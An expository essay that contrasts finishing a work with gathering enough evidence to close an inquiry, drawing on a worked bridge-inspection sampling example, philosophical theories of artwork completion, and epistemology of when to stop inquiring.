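# Knowing when a work is finished and knowing when an inquiry has enough evidence

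## What it means for a work or an inquiry to be done

A person can be done with something she is making or with a question she is trying to answer. An artefact is anything people make on purpose, such as a painting, a bridge, a computer program or a written report. An inquiry is an attempt to answer a question by gathering and weighing evidence. Philosophers of art have long asked when an artwork is finished, and statisticians, philosophers of science and people who run medical trials have asked when an inquiry has enough evidence. The two decisions are easy to confuse because people use the word "done" for both, and the same person often makes both about the same piece of work.

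In an invented example, an inspector must report whether a bridge with 40 joints is sound. She picks 12 joints at random, examines them and finds no cracks. Her report opens with this finding, explains her method, lists the joints she examined and ends with her signature. It is clear and well organized, and a colleague who reads the draft can't think of anything to add. The report is finished, but it is harder to say whether she has examined enough joints to judge the whole bridge.

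### Stopping, finishing and abandoning

An activity stops when it ends, whatever the reason. A bridge inspector stops examining joints when she climbs down, whether she has seen enough, the light has gone or her employer has called her away. To finish, she has to meet a standard, a condition that the work or inquiry must satisfy. If the activity ends for good and the standard is still unmet, she has abandoned it. This sense of "abandon" is broader than the ordinary one, because it doesn't require a decision or blame. If a storm drives her off the bridge and nobody ever goes back, she has abandoned the inspection.

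People can also keep working on something after it is finished. If an inspector's report met every requirement on Tuesday, it was finished then, even if the inspector is still rewording it on Thursday.

Linguists and philosophers have found a similar distinction in the way verbs work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on events sets out a typology that goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler. An activity, such as walking uphill, has no natural finishing point, and any part of it is also walking uphill. An accomplishment, such as climbing a mountain, may have a culmination. While Anita is walking uphill, it is already true that she walked uphill, but while she is climbing the mountain, she has not yet climbed it. Adding an object to the verb can be enough to turn an activity into an accomplishment. *Event Classes*, a Simon Fraser University teaching page on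 syntax, gives the examples "Henry likes to paint", which involves no goal, and "Henry is painting the house", in which the house is the goal. Henry can stop painting in either case, but only in the second does he have something to finish.

"Examining joints" is an activity, and "inspecting the bridge" is an accomplishment. By her sixth joint, the inspector has examined joints but has not yet inspected the bridge. The grammar implies that inspecting a bridge has an end, but it doesn't determine whether that end comes at the twelfth joint or the fortieth, so she has to get the standard from somewhere else. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers also doubt that facts about verbs reveal anything about events themselves.

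The American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov has separate terms for studies that have finished and studies that have stopped early, according to a glossary at the University of North Carolina. A "completed" study has ended normally, with the last participant's last visit. A "terminated" study has stopped early and will not start again, while a "suspended" study has stopped early but may resume. This last distinction also matters for the bridge, because an inspector who goes home for the night has stopped work without abandoning the inspection.

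All of these labels describe how a study went compared with its plan, which doesn't settle whether it answered its question. In *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015) examined the 7,646 clinical trials that had results in the registry in February 2013, and found 905 that had been terminated after enrolling at least one participant. In 350 of these (39%), the main reason was that participants were joining too slowly. Most of those look like plain abandonment. But 193 (21%) were terminated because of the trial's own data on benefit or harm. Williams and colleagues suggest that the balance of risk and benefit in these trials had come to look either unacceptable or too clear to justify collecting more data.

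Most of these 193 trials stopped before reaching their planned number of participants, but some had already answered the question they set out to answer. It is difficult to say how many, because the stated reasons for stopping often mixed efficacy with safety, so Williams and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two, and because the trials' sponsors (the organisations responsible for them) decided whether to call a trial terminated. Still, the figures are enough to show that ending a trial early is different from abandoning it.

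Suppose a bridge inspector plans to examine 12 joints, finds a crack right through the third, and stops there. She has abandoned her plan, but if she only had to find out whether every joint is sound, she has finished her inquiry. Whether "abandoned" or "finished" fits depends on the standard, so when somebody claims to be done, it is worth asking by what standard.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when to end a process, given what has happened so far. One of the simplest kind is "Examine 12 joints, then stop", which has a bridge inspector stop at the same point whatever she finds. Under the rule "Examine joints in random order until you find a crack or run out of joints", when she stops depends on what she finds. If 4 of a bridge's 40 joints are cracked, she will on average find the first crack at about the eighth joint (41/5, or 8.2). If none are cracked, she will examine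 all 40. She could also combine the two rules and stop at the first crack or after 12 joints, whichever comes first.

The instruction "stop as soon as you have examined the last cracked joint" isn't a stopping rule, even though an inspector who could follow it would miss no cracks and waste no effort after the last one. To follow it at the seventeenth joint, she would have to know whether any of the remaining 23 is cracked, which is what she is on the bridge to find out. The phrase "given what has happened so far" excludes rules of this kind, and probability theorists build the same restriction into their formal definition.

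The restriction especially affects inquiries. The inspector would most like to decide when to stop by the true state of the joints, but until she has examined every joint, she has to use a substitute such as a count, a time limit, or a run of clean results.

A stopping rule can also be a bad one. If an inspector's rule is to stop at lunchtime, she can abandon the inspection by following it exactly.

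Writing also has stopping rules, though people seldom state them. The inspector might stop revising when every heading on the standard form has something under it and a colleague can follow the argument without help. She and the colleague can check both conditions by reading the document. The conditions are less clear for art, and philosophers disagree about whether a painting is finished because its maker decided to leave it as it is or because of how it looks to a viewer.

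### What twelve clean joints leave open

Suppose that 4 of the 40 joints are cracked and, generously, that the inspector never overlooks a crack in a joint she examines. How likely is it that the 12 she examines include none of the cracked ones?

It is easiest to start from the cracked joints. She leaves 28 joints unexamined, so the chance that the first cracked joint is among those 28 is 28/40. If it is, 27 unexamined joints remain among the other 39, and the chance that the second cracked joint is one of them is 27/39. The same reasoning gives 26/38 for the third and 25/37 for the fourth. Multiplied together:

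(28 × 27 × 26 × 25) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.224

If many inspectors examined this bridge in the same way, about 22% of them would see no cracks at all. Each could then write the same report she would have written about a sound bridge, so the report's clarity and good order don't help a reader tell whether the bridge is cracked.

The 22% is the probability of a clean sample *if* the bridge has four cracked joints, not the probability that the bridge has four cracked joints. To work out the second probability from the first, she would need some idea of how likely cracks were before she looked.

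The result also depends on how many cracks one is worried about and how many joints she examines. The table gives the chance of missing every cracked joint:

| Cracked joints on the bridge | 12 examined | 21 examined | 30 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 48% | 25% |
| 2 | 48% | 22% | 6% |
| 4 | 22% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 4% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

Examining twelve joints is a decent test for widespread cracking but a poor one for a single bad joint. If four joints are cracked, she needs to examine 21 to bring the chance of missing all four below 5%. If only one is cracked, she needs to examine 39, which is nearly every joint on the bridge. How many are enough also depends on whether one cracked joint is a nuisance or a disaster, and on what it costs to examine another.

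Suppose the bridge's owner requires a chance below 5% of missing four cracked joints. Then the inspector has finished her report, but she must examine nine more joints to finish her inspection. The opposite can also happen. A second inspector finishes his inspection by carefully examining all 40 joints, but he has barely begun his report because his only notes are a page of scrawl that nobody else can read.

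### Four questions about the two standards

Comparing the two standards means asking four questions about each of them.

The standard for the report seems to be about the report itself, and perhaps the people who have to use it: whether the parts are there, whether they fit together, and whether a reader can follow them. The standard for the inspection is about the joints, including the 28 the inspector never saw, and what may happen to people on the bridge if she is wrong.

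Someone has to set the standard for being done. The bridge's owner may issue a form for the inspector's report or leave its shape to her professional judgment. A painter usually has more freedom than the inspector. For the inspection, someone also has to decide that a 5% chance of missing four cracks is tolerable and a 22% chance is not. It isn't obvious that the inspector should decide this, since she does not have to drive over the bridge every morning.

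Mistakes about the two also come to light in different ways. The first careful reader will probably notice if she has left out a page, but readers may go over the report many times without finding a crack she missed. That mistake will be discovered only if somebody goes back to the bridge or a joint fails. Either can take years, and if the crack never grows, the mistake may never be discovered.

It seems that a reader can tell whether the report is finished by examining the report itself. She can sometimes also tell from it that the inspection gathered too little evidence. If she knows the owner's requirement, she can see that the inspector examined 12 of the 40 joints, work out the 22%, and conclude that the inspection fell short. But she cannot tell from the report whether the other 28 joints are cracked, and if nobody has set a requirement, she must also decide how much risk is acceptable.

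These questions apply to any judge, human or not, but one hypothesis about machines is that they can judge whether a work is finished better than they can judge whether the evidence is enough. The claim is comparative, so a machine that was poor at both judgments could still support it by being worse at judging evidence, and one that was equally good at both would count against it. Some researchers already score the two separately. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (language models that act in steps, using tools such as search or code) write follow-ups to scientific papers, and graded the follow-ups on "completeness", whether all the required parts were there, and on "sufficiency", whether the work met the bar that a scientist in the field had set.

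## What makes an artwork finished

Unlike the bridge inspector, a painter usually has no form to check her work against. She may have a patron and a deadline, but it isn't obvious that anyone else can overrule her when she says the painting needs more work. Most philosophers who have asked what makes an artwork finished have therefore looked for the answer in the artist's mind. It has proved hard to say what in the artist's mind makes a work finished, because artists are sometimes threatened into declaring a work done, and sometimes declare it done and then repaint it.

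Whether an artwork is finished has practical consequences. Trogdon and Livingston point out in *The Complete Work* (2014) that a work can legally count as derivative only if it derives from an earlier, completed work. Showing an unfinished work to the public can also violate the artist's rights.

### Two kinds of completion

Paisley Livingston distinguishes two ways a work can be complete. A work is genetically complete if its maker has decided, or become disposed, to leave it as it is. It is aesthetically complete if it seems whole to someone who looks at it, with nothing missing or superfluous. Corsa (2019), in *Philosophy of Digital Art as Collaboration*, connects the aesthetic sense with the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who wrote of a work "worthy of standing by itself, as an object of aesthetic enjoyment".

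People already rely on the genetic sense when they talk about old paintings. Livingston (1999), in *Counting fragments, and Frenhofer's paradox*, gives Vermeer's *View of Delft* as an example. Hardly anyone would deny that Vermeer had completed the picture before inept restorers added coloured varnish to make it look antique. There is also very good evidence that he had not yet finished it when he made several alterations, including painting over a figure in the foreground. Only Vermeer's changes were part of making the picture, although the restorers also changed how it looks.

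A deliberate fragment shows the difference between the two senses. Trogdon and Livingston imagine two identical heaps of old stones. One is the remains of a Romanesque chapel whose builders had to stop work. The other is a sham ruin built in the eighteenth century to give a patron's garden an air of antiquity. Only the sham ruin is genetically complete, even though it looks as if half of it is missing. Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony is the opposite case. The two movements he completed may satisfy a listener entirely, but that doesn't guarantee that he was done with the symphony.

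The example of the stones is also evidence against the theory that a work is finished when its observable features meet some artistic standard. If the two heaps look the same, they meet the same standards, but only one is finished. A visitor could tell which one only by finding out what the builders were trying to do.

Honoré de Balzac's story *The Unknown Masterpiece* is a harder case. The painter Frenhofer has spent ten years on a portrait of a woman. He admits that he thought it finished one evening but saw his mistake in the morning light. Later he declares it perfect and shows it to two other painters, who find a confusion of lines and colours with a single lifelike foot in one corner. Soon afterwards he burns his pictures and dies. If his declaration was enough, the portrait was genetically complete when he showed it, though only he saw it as whole. The surviving foot suggests that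 he had painted over a better picture.

### The artist's judgment, and what she does next

On the simplest psychological theory, a work is complete if and only if the artist has judged that it is. Trogdon and Livingston test this with a film director who accepts that her film is done because a dictator has threatened her with death. Years later she regains control of the film and finishes it, so it seems wrong to say that it was already complete when she gave in. A bump on the head wouldn't finish the film either, even if it left her sincerely believing that the film was done. This second case answers the objection that a frightened director only pretends to judge that her film is done.

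Requiring a reflective judgment, free of coercion, handles both cases but not that of Théodore Géricault. He decided that *The Raft of the Medusa* was done and sent it to the foyer of the building where he was going to exhibit it. Shortly afterwards he looked again, reversed his decision and significantly changed the composition. Nobody had forced his first decision, but it is natural to say that the painting wasn't finished at that point.

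Livingston and Archer (2010), in *Artistic collaboration and the completion of works of art*, therefore require an effective completion decision. The artist must decide, without coercion, that the work is complete, and that decision must end her creative work on it. Géricault's first decision did not qualify because he later overrode it.

This seems right about Géricault, but it means that whether his painting was finished on the day it left the studio depends on what he did afterwards. Nobody, including him, could have been sure that day. A painter therefore can't decide when to put down her brush by following the rule "stop once you have made a decision that you will never reverse", just as the bridge inspector couldn't follow "stop after the last cracked joint". This doesn't refute the account, because a definition doesn't have to double as advice.

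Other decisions do contain a rule. In what Livingston and Archer call an extended completion decision, the artist chooses in advance a procedure that will determine when the work is finished. In a timed writing competition, for example, a writer may accept that her story will be complete when the time runs out, whatever state it is in. Corsa also reports Livingston's example of the topiary ruins at a castle in Derbyshire, which were finished only when the shrubs had grown to match what the artist had in mind, after he had stopped working on them.

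The same idea applies to some collaborative works. In the Surrealists' game *le cadavre exquis* (the exquisite corpse), each artist adds to a work without seeing what the earlier ones contributed. They agree beforehand that it will be complete when the last artist has finished, however it looks, so none of them has to judge the whole. It is harder to see what an effective decision would be when two collaborators haven't agreed on a procedure and one of them keeps repainting.

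Even so, an artist may be able to finish a work without deciding anything about it, and Trogdon and Livingston describe three cases. In the first, an artist with no general idea of what completion is makes a drawing, likes it and moves on to something else without ever thinking that it is finished. In the second, Picasso apparently said of *Guernica* that he didn't know whether it was finished, but that it could go to the World's Fair in Paris anyway. In the third, an artist stops work but has no settled belief that the piece is done, because she doesn't know whether she could improve it or whether she will later want to try. The drawing and *Guernica* seem complete, and the third work might be.

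### The completion disposition

Trogdon and Livingston replace the decision with a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way when the occasion arises. Their definition has several parts:

- A *revision invitation scenario* is a case in which it becomes salient to an artist that she could make significant changes to her work. For example, a painter announces that she has finally got a necklace right, and a friend who shares her studio wonders whether the shadow could be darker.
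- An artist has a *refrainment disposition* if she is disposed to refrain from making significant changes in such scenarios.
- A *completion disposition* is a refrainment disposition that rests on the artist's rational capacities, which consist of various beliefs, desires and further mental dispositions.

On their account, a work becomes complete when its artist acquires a completion disposition towards it, and not before.

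An artist can have a refrainment disposition even if there are unusual conditions in which she would change the work, just as a vase is fragile even though it won't break inside its packing. For example, she might repaint a finished picture if someone threatened to bomb the Louvre unless she did. Only artistically significant changes count, so a novelist may have finished her novel even if she would still correct a misspelling, but not if she would change the overall plot. Refraining is also something an artist does on purpose, for instance by sending the picture to her dealer and going on holiday, so a painter kept from the canvas by a heart attack has not refrained from changing it.

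The last part of the definition, about rational capacities, comes from Immanuel Kant, who denied that a honeycomb is a work of art because bees don't make it by reasoned choice. For Trogdon and Livingston, an artist's disposition to leave a work alone must come from her reasoning about art and how to make it. Her reasons can include beliefs about artistic value, but also a deadline or a wish to stay within a budget.

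Trogdon and Livingston use this account to explain why the coerced director's film was incomplete. The dictator's threat did give her a disposition to leave the film alone, but it came from her fear of what would happen if she touched it. That fear eclipsed her reasons about which projects were worth pursuing and how to carry them out, so she had no completion disposition. When she finished the film years later, her disposition came from those reasons. An artist might also stop because a curator is pressing her, though she would have liked another month. Trogdon and Livingston say that such mild pressure is common and doesn't prevent completion, but they don't say where mild pressure becomes extreme.

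It is also unclear which reasons for leaving a work alone count. The account excludes an artist who does so because she believes she is abandoning the work as incomplete. But an artist who made a drawing with no idea of completion can't have that belief. Suppose she dropped the drawing because it bored her, rather than because she liked it. If only reasons about the drawing's merits count, she hasn't finished it, but then it is hard to see why a budget should count. If practical reasons are enough, it is hard to see why boredom isn't. The account works well for artists who know the difference between finishing and giving up, but it seems to depend on their understanding of that difference.

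A joint work is finished only when every artist who made it has acquired a completion disposition. If one painter keeps reopening a canvas that her partner is happy to leave, it remains incomplete for both of them. The artists must also be genuine collaborators, meaning that they take themselves to share a project and recognise each other's plans.

### Artists who change their minds

The philosopher K. E. Gover thinks the disposition account gets ambivalent artists wrong, because a disposition can come and go. Géricault might have acquired a completion disposition, lost it when he saw the canvas in the foyer, and acquired another after repainting it. The painting would then seem to have gone from complete to incomplete and back again, which the account rules out.

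Trogdon and Livingston (2015), in *Artwork Completion*, accept that on their account a finished work cannot become unfinished when the artist loses the disposition. A work is complete if the artist *has acquired* the disposition, and losing it later doesn't change the fact that she acquired it. They don't think this is a problem, because it is unclear that a finished work can become unfinished at all unless someone destroys or damages it. They think Géricault probably had not acquired the disposition when he sent the canvas off, because he changed it so soon afterwards.

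The reply makes their view consistent, but it gives little reason to prefer "has acquired" to "has". A painter might leave a canvas alone for ten years, content with it, and then repaint the sky. Fileva, in her review of Gover's book *Art and Authority* (2018), reports Gover's view that artworks are only ever provisionally finished, because completion depends on attitudes that the artist may later give up. On this view the painting can become unfinished again, whereas for Trogdon and Livingston it was finished all along. They take no stand on whether a work can survive a significant change after completion. According to Corsa, many philosophers hold that any further artistic change to a complete work produces a new work, as when Marcel Duchamp drew a moustache on a postcard of the *Mona Lisa*. That sounds right for Duchamp, but it is odder to say that the painter replaced her own painting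 with a different one by repainting its sky. Gover's view avoids this result, though it means that no living artist can put a work's completion beyond doubt.

Gover's other objections seem easier to answer. As Trogdon and Livingston understand her, she suspects that an artist can't have the disposition without also judging that the work is complete, which would bring back the judgment theory. They reply by describing an artist who believes that all art is necessarily incomplete. This artist compares her piece with changes that come to mind, senses that it is best left alone and leaves it, without ever believing that it is complete. Gover also objects that there is no precise moment at which *The Raft of the Medusa* became complete. Trogdon and Livingston answer that "complete" is a vague word, and so are words for psychological states.

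She also objects that people can know a work is complete without inferring anything from the artist's behaviour. Trogdon and Livingston deny this. The evidence can be indirect, such as letters, diaries and published texts, but someone still has to draw an inference from it. Their discussion of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* shows how uncertain that inference can be. The critic Wayne Booth argued that Sterne grew tired of the book and decided to end it with the ninth volume, which introduces no new suspense to sell a tenth. R. F. Brissenden thought Sterne had committed himself to a book he could extend forever. Trogdon and Livingston side with Booth, mainly because Sterne wrote no more volumes and turned to another book. Finding out whether someone else's work is finished is therefore itself an inquiry, and it can end without a firm answer.

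Gover also argues, in the chapter *When the Work Is Finished*, that completing a work and ratifying it as one's own are logically separate, though people often confuse them. Fileva describes Gover's example of the painter Helen Frankenthaler, who rejected some of her own pictures as unworthy of her name. An artist could finish a painting, see that it is bad, and keep it hidden for the rest of her life.

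### Publication, plans and pluralism

All of these theories make completion depend on something other people can't see directly. In 2008 Darren Hudson Hick proposed a more public test, which Corsa sets out. Under this test, a work is finished if the artist consents without coercion to its publication, meaning its release to the public at large, and doesn't explicitly declare it unfinished. *Guernica* passes, since Picasso let the World's Fair exhibit it and said only that he didn't know whether it was done. The test doesn't depend on what the artist does later.

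Livingston has long objected that artists can display works in progress. Hick allows for this if the work carries a notice such as "Draft: Not for Quotation". But an artist might forget the notice, and it would be strange if forgetting it finished the work. Hick's condition is also only sufficient, so it doesn't settle whether a drawing kept in a drawer is finished. In *When a Work Is Finished* (2008), his response to Hick, Livingston proposed a more ambitious analysis, close to the effective-decision account that he and Archer defended two years later.

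Guy Rohrbaugh rejects all psychological theories because he thinks they misdescribe the artist's point of view. A painter who wonders whether her picture is finished looks at the picture, and doesn't seem to be asking about her own tendencies. Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, sketches a similar account, in which a complete work is complete because its artist has an intention that includes a plan for making something with certain artistic features, and the work satisfies that plan. Whether the work satisfies the plan is not a psychological matter, although having the plan is.

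Trogdon doubts the objection that appeals to the artist's point of view. People can wonder whether a glass contains water without wondering whether it contains H2O, although water is H2O. Likewise, a painter could wonder whether her picture is finished without wondering about her dispositions, even if the picture's being finished consists in her having a certain disposition. This seems a fair answer, but the plan account is also attractive because it gives the painter something to check. Its weakness is that plans can be loose and can change. Orson Welles worked on and off for decades on a film of *Don Quixote* and never finished it, partly for lack of money and partly because he kept changing his mind about what sort of film he wanted. And if a painter's whole plan is to make a portrait of her sister that she won't want to alter, whether the portrait satisfies the plan still depends on her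 dispositions.

Perhaps these philosophers are answering different questions. *How to Understand the Completion of Art* (Grafton-Cardwell, 2020) defends pluralism, the view that there are many kinds of completion and that none is objectively more important than the others. Grafton-Cardwell argues that the existing theories fail as accounts of a single kind of completion, and that people who ask whether a work is complete have different interests. For example, a conservator wants to know which state of a painting to restore, and a publisher wants to know whether she may print a manuscript. The artist's last uncoerced decision might settle the conservator's question, while Hick's condition looks better suited to the publisher's.

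Pluralism explains why each theory fits some cases so well, but it doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail when interests conflict. The artist's authority over completion may not determine that either. Fileva recounts a dispute between the artist Christoph Büchel and the Massachusetts Museum of Contemporary Art, which had agreed to work together on a huge installation. After several months and hundreds of thousands of dollars, the museum ran out of money. It wanted to show the installation unfinished, but Büchel didn't want the public to see it. They went to court and eventually settled. Gover sides moderately with the museum, because an artist's freedom to disown a work doesn't entitle him to use other people's resources and give nothing back. Büchel could have had the authority to decide whether the installation was finished and still have lost the argument about whether to show it.

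### Works by the dead and works by nobody

Edward Elgar left a fragment of a third symphony, and Anthony Payne later used it to make a complete symphony. Trogdon and Livingston conclude that there are two works. Elgar's will remain incomplete because he never acquired a completion disposition. Payne's is a complete derivative work, and he is its sole author. The two men didn't collaborate, since Elgar never saw himself as sharing a project with Payne.

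Bacharach and Tollefsen (2015), in *You complete me*, object that recent accounts of completion rule out posthumous works. They argue that someone else can complete a dead artist's unfinished work, and that it can be right to attribute the result to that artist.

This objection is strongest against the disposition account, because the dead acquire no dispositions. Suppose a painter dies with one glove left to paint, after telling her assistant exactly how to paint it and that the portrait will then be done. On the disposition account she never finishes it, which seems harsh. But her instruction looks like an extended completion decision, so on Livingston and Archer's account the assistant can seemingly finish the portrait for her. The same could be true on the plan account, if the glove comes out as she planned. Neither account helps as much with Elgar, whose plan for the rest of the symphony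 may never have been detailed enough for anybody to carry out.

Trogdon (2024) raises the stranger problem of a film that may have no author. The example is *Casino Royale*, the 1967 James Bond spoof, which had seven directors and twelve screenwriters. The directors shot separate episodes under instructions not to talk to each other, and one of them later filmed sequences to connect the episodes. The producer, Charles Feldman, said that he had lost control and didn't know what had been shot. Trogdon suggests that the directors may have intended only to shoot the scenes in their contracts, not to make a film, and that Feldman may not have been ultimately responsible for the result on his own. One can doubt this about the real *Casino Royale*, but the problem only requires that such a film be possible.

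An authorless film like this is a puzzle because it could surely be finished. If the making of an ordinary film can reach an appropriate end, so can the making of an authorless one. The studio released *Casino Royale*, and critics don't treat it as unfinished. But both the psychological accounts and the plan account explain completion by the states or plans of a work's authors. A curator may also have plans for a painting, but they don't count because she isn't its author. On these accounts, nobody's states or plans could complete a work that has no author.

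To solve this puzzle, Trogdon considers whether an authored work is complete partly because its author intends, for the right kind of reason, to stop working on it, and partly because of facts about convention and context, such as the fact that no contributor is still working on it. An authorless work could then be complete because of convention and context alone. But if those facts are enough to complete an authorless work, they seem to be enough for an authored one too, and the author's intention no longer helps explain why the work is complete. Trogdon leaves the puzzle unresolved. A pluralist might say that *Casino Royale* is complete only in a sense that matters to studios and audiences, but she would then have to explain why that sense isn't good enough for other films.

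### How artists stop, and how they can be wrong

Artists' reports about stopping are less tidy than any of these accounts. In December 1979 Ingmar Bergman wrote in his shooting script for *From the Life of the Marionettes* that he had made a disgusting and unpleasant film and was glad to have done so. He left it unchanged, agreed to its release and went on to other projects. Picasso let *Guernica* go without knowing whether it was done. Fileva recalls that Marcel Proust is said to have made many late changes to volumes he had at first thought complete. Philosophers and critics picked these stories about famous people to make a point, so they don't show how most artists stop. But they make it hard to believe that an artist always knows when her work is finished.

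An artist can be wrong about whether she is still disposed to change a work. If Trogdon and Livingston are right about Géricault, he sincerely judged that his painting was finished while he was still disposed to change it. His mistake was discovered because he saw the canvas again. Had he died on the way to the foyer, people would probably have called the painting finished, and nobody would have discovered the mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a painter who doubts that a picture is done may never touch it again.

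An artist can also be wrong about the work. A sculptor may notice that the marble nose she carved is larger than she had thought. On the plan account, the sculpture was unfinished if the plan called for a smaller nose, even if she had been content with it. On the disposition account, it was finished if she was already disposed to leave a nose that size alone.

It is doubtful that an artist can be wrong about whether her work is finished merely because other people find it incomplete. John Ruskin derided paintings by James McNeill Whistler as "unfinished". Trogdon and Livingston reply that critics like Ruskin confuse works they disapprove of with works the artist never finished. If Whistler meant his paintings to look as they did, Ruskin's criticism applied at most to their aesthetic completion.

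Frenhofer can't defend himself in the same way. He had wanted to paint a woman who seemed alive, but his visitors could find only her foot. When he let them in, he may have been as settled as any artist could be in his decision that the portrait was finished. On a decision account, that might be enough to make it finished, at least until he turned against it. But it was not finished according to his own plan, and his visitors saw this by looking at the canvas, though he had missed it in ten years of looking.

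## When evidence is enough to close a question

Frenhofer's visitors could see his mistake on the canvas, but the bridge inspector can't see what she has missed when she decides whether she has looked enough. Until recently, most philosophers who studied knowledge asked what a person should believe on the evidence she already has, and said little about when she should stop collecting it.

### Opening and closing a question

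Jane Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, compares a detective with a trash collector who picks up the same items at a crime scene. Only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only she picks up the items to find out. Friedman therefore treats inquiry as a state of mind rather than a set of movements. An inquirer has an attitude towards a question, such as wondering or curiosity. She aims to answer the question and is at least somewhat alert to information that bears on it. So an inspector can still be inquiring into the state of a bridge while she eats her lunch.

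Friedman also argues that people inquire into a question if and only if they are suspending judgment about it. Suspending judgment is a neutral attitude and not just a lack of belief either way, which even a rock has. She thinks the neutrality is at least partly an openness to further inquiry. She finds a similar idea in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who held that people who think they know how things are can't consistently go on investigating them.

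A person closes an inquiry when they stop treating its question as open, whether or not they act on the answer. According to Willard-Kyle (2022), in *Valuable ignorance*, they do this by fully believing a complete answer. If Ann, Beatrice and Chani are the only runners in a race, "Ann came last" only partly answers "Who won?", so someone who believes it can keep wondering. Someone who stops wondering without a complete answer has abandoned the inquiry, as Willard-Kyle did when he stopped wondering how Santa delivers all the presents in one night.

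In *Justified Closure of Inquiry*, Kraig Martin understands closing an inquiry more broadly, as deciding to stop looking for evidence without expecting to start again. As a child he wondered whether Corvettes were faster than Porsches. He never found out, but he counts that inquiry as closed because he stopped caring. Willard-Kyle's narrower use is more helpful here, because someone can lose interest in a question without judging that they have enough evidence.

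### What the evidence supports, and whether to look for more

A bridge inspector who has examined 12 joints and found no defects might ask, "Is this enough evidence?" She may be asking what those joints show about the bridge, or whether she should examine a thirteenth.

Suppose that before she looked, she thought it equally likely that the bridge had no cracked joints and that it had exactly four. If it has none, she was bound to find 12 clean joints. If it has four, her chance of doing so was about 22%. The probability that the bridge is sound is now:

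0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.224) ≈ 0.82

That answers the first question, but the second, whether to look further, also depends on how easily she can inspect more joints. If a flood has put the other 28 out of reach, there is no point in trying. If she is standing next to the thirteenth joint with a lamp in her hand, she probably ought to look. In both cases, her evidence makes it 82% probable that the bridge is sound.

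A person can even act on both answers at once. Willard-Kyle cites the philosophers Richard Hall and Charles Johnson, who think people should accept whatever their present evidence supports and also keep gathering evidence. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) describes an "epistemic purist" who thinks only the first question belongs to the theory of knowledge. The purist sees whether to gather more evidence as a question about how to spend one's time. Friedman isn't a purist, and neither are most people who have proposed rules for closing an inquiry.

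### Justification, knowledge and certainty

One possible rule is that people may close a question once they are justified in believing an answer to it. Martin points out that people can also be justified in stopping because they no longer care, so he restricts the rule to cases in which the *evidence* justifies closing. He then considers someone with a lottery ticket. She has excellent evidence that it will lose and is justified in believing that it will, but in many cases she isn't justified in closing the question and should keep the ticket and check the draw.

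The same problem arises in inspecting bridges. If an inspector knows that 999 out of every 1,000 bridges of a certain design are sound, she could justifiably believe that the next one is sound before she gets out of her van. But it would be odd to say she had gathered enough evidence about that bridge.

Perhaps the ticket holder should check only because she could win so much money. Martin considers adding that closing the question must also maximise her expected benefit, but he thinks this confuses what her evidence justifies with what would benefit her. Following the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, he distinguishes ordinary justification from a stronger kind that knowledge requires. The ticket holder has only the ordinary kind, and Martin's final rule is that a person's evidence justifies closing an inquiry when her belief has the stronger kind. This gives the right answer about the lottery.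 However, Martin argues that the ticket holder lacks knowledge partly on the grounds that she isn't justified in closing the question, so the rule would give little help to someone who didn't already know whether she could close a question.

A more popular standard is knowledge. Willard-Kyle formulates it as the Knowledge Rule: someone taking up a question ought to close it if and only if she would thereby come to know the complete answer. He accepts that she ought to close it only if she would know the answer, but denies that she ought to close it as soon as she would know it.

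Willard-Kyle compares inquiry with studying for an exam. A law student has to pass, simply because she is a student, but she may also want an A. No single grade tells every student when to stop studying, because that depends partly on what she is aiming for. Similarly, he thinks every inquirer has to reach knowledge but may reasonably want more, such as extra justification, knowing that she knows, or understanding the answer well enough to explain it.

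In Willard-Kyle's main example, a detective has gone through 19 of 20 bins of evidence and is rightly very confident that a suspect is innocent. If she made up her mind now, she would know it. But she is thorough and still curious, so she goes on wondering until she has looked in the last bin. This seems permissible, and stopping at 19 might have been permissible too. If so, an inquirer can be permitted to close a question before she is required to. Willard-Kyle thinks the same is true for other standards short of absolute certainty, such as truth or fit with the evidence. No single standard separates the inquiries that people must close from those that they may not close.

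One might object that the detective keeps going only because her job requires it, and not for reasons to do with knowledge as such. Willard-Kyle responds with the example of Coco, a new birder. Her companion Till correctly tells her that the bird across the garden is a cuckoo, and she could know this by taking his word for it. Instead she fetches her binoculars and a field guide. Little depends on the answer and nobody is paying her, but she still seems to be inquiring well.

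This is convincing about Coco, but it makes the right stopping point depend on which aims are reasonable, and Willard-Kyle admits he has no full theory of that. He does think people can aim too high. Someone who sees a parked car and goes over to kick the tyres, in case it is a cleverly designed façade, has set herself a bizarre standard.

Willard-Kyle's argument doesn't rule out requiring certainty, since nobody can aim higher than that, but the requirement faces a difficulty that Rancourt describes. People's reasons for their beliefs never rule out all doubt, yet it seems that people must rule out all doubt to close their deliberation and form a full belief. If the certainty has to come from the reasons, nobody could ever close an inquiry, because even an inspector who has examined all 40 joints may have overlooked a hairline crack. If *feeling* certain is enough, a careless inspector could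 close her inquiry at the second joint. Some philosophers hold that inquiry aims at being sure, but a person can aim at something without having to continue until she gets it.

### Checking what one already knows

Willard-Kyle accepts that people ought not to wonder about a question while they know the answer, so his detective has to hold off believing that the suspect is innocent in order to go on wondering. Elise Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, thinks the detective could know this and still keep inquiring.

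Woodard defines double-checking a claim as inquiring into whether it is true when you already had a belief, or something like a belief, about it and haven't forgotten that you did. Looking at the evidence without inquiring doesn't count. If Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to calm an anxious friend, she isn't double-checking, because the question isn't open for her. Gwenyth, who thinks she bought tickets and looks up the confirmation to make sure, is double-checking.

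Woodard gives several examples of people who seem to know something and check it anyway. Deming knows she locked her door, but goes back and tries it to be sure. Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets *x* = 15, and then puts 15 back into the equation. A research team knows from light microscopy that red blood platelets contain dense bodies, but looks for them again with an electron microscope. Because the electron microscope relies on different physical processes, it could reveal an error that would recur with light microscopy.

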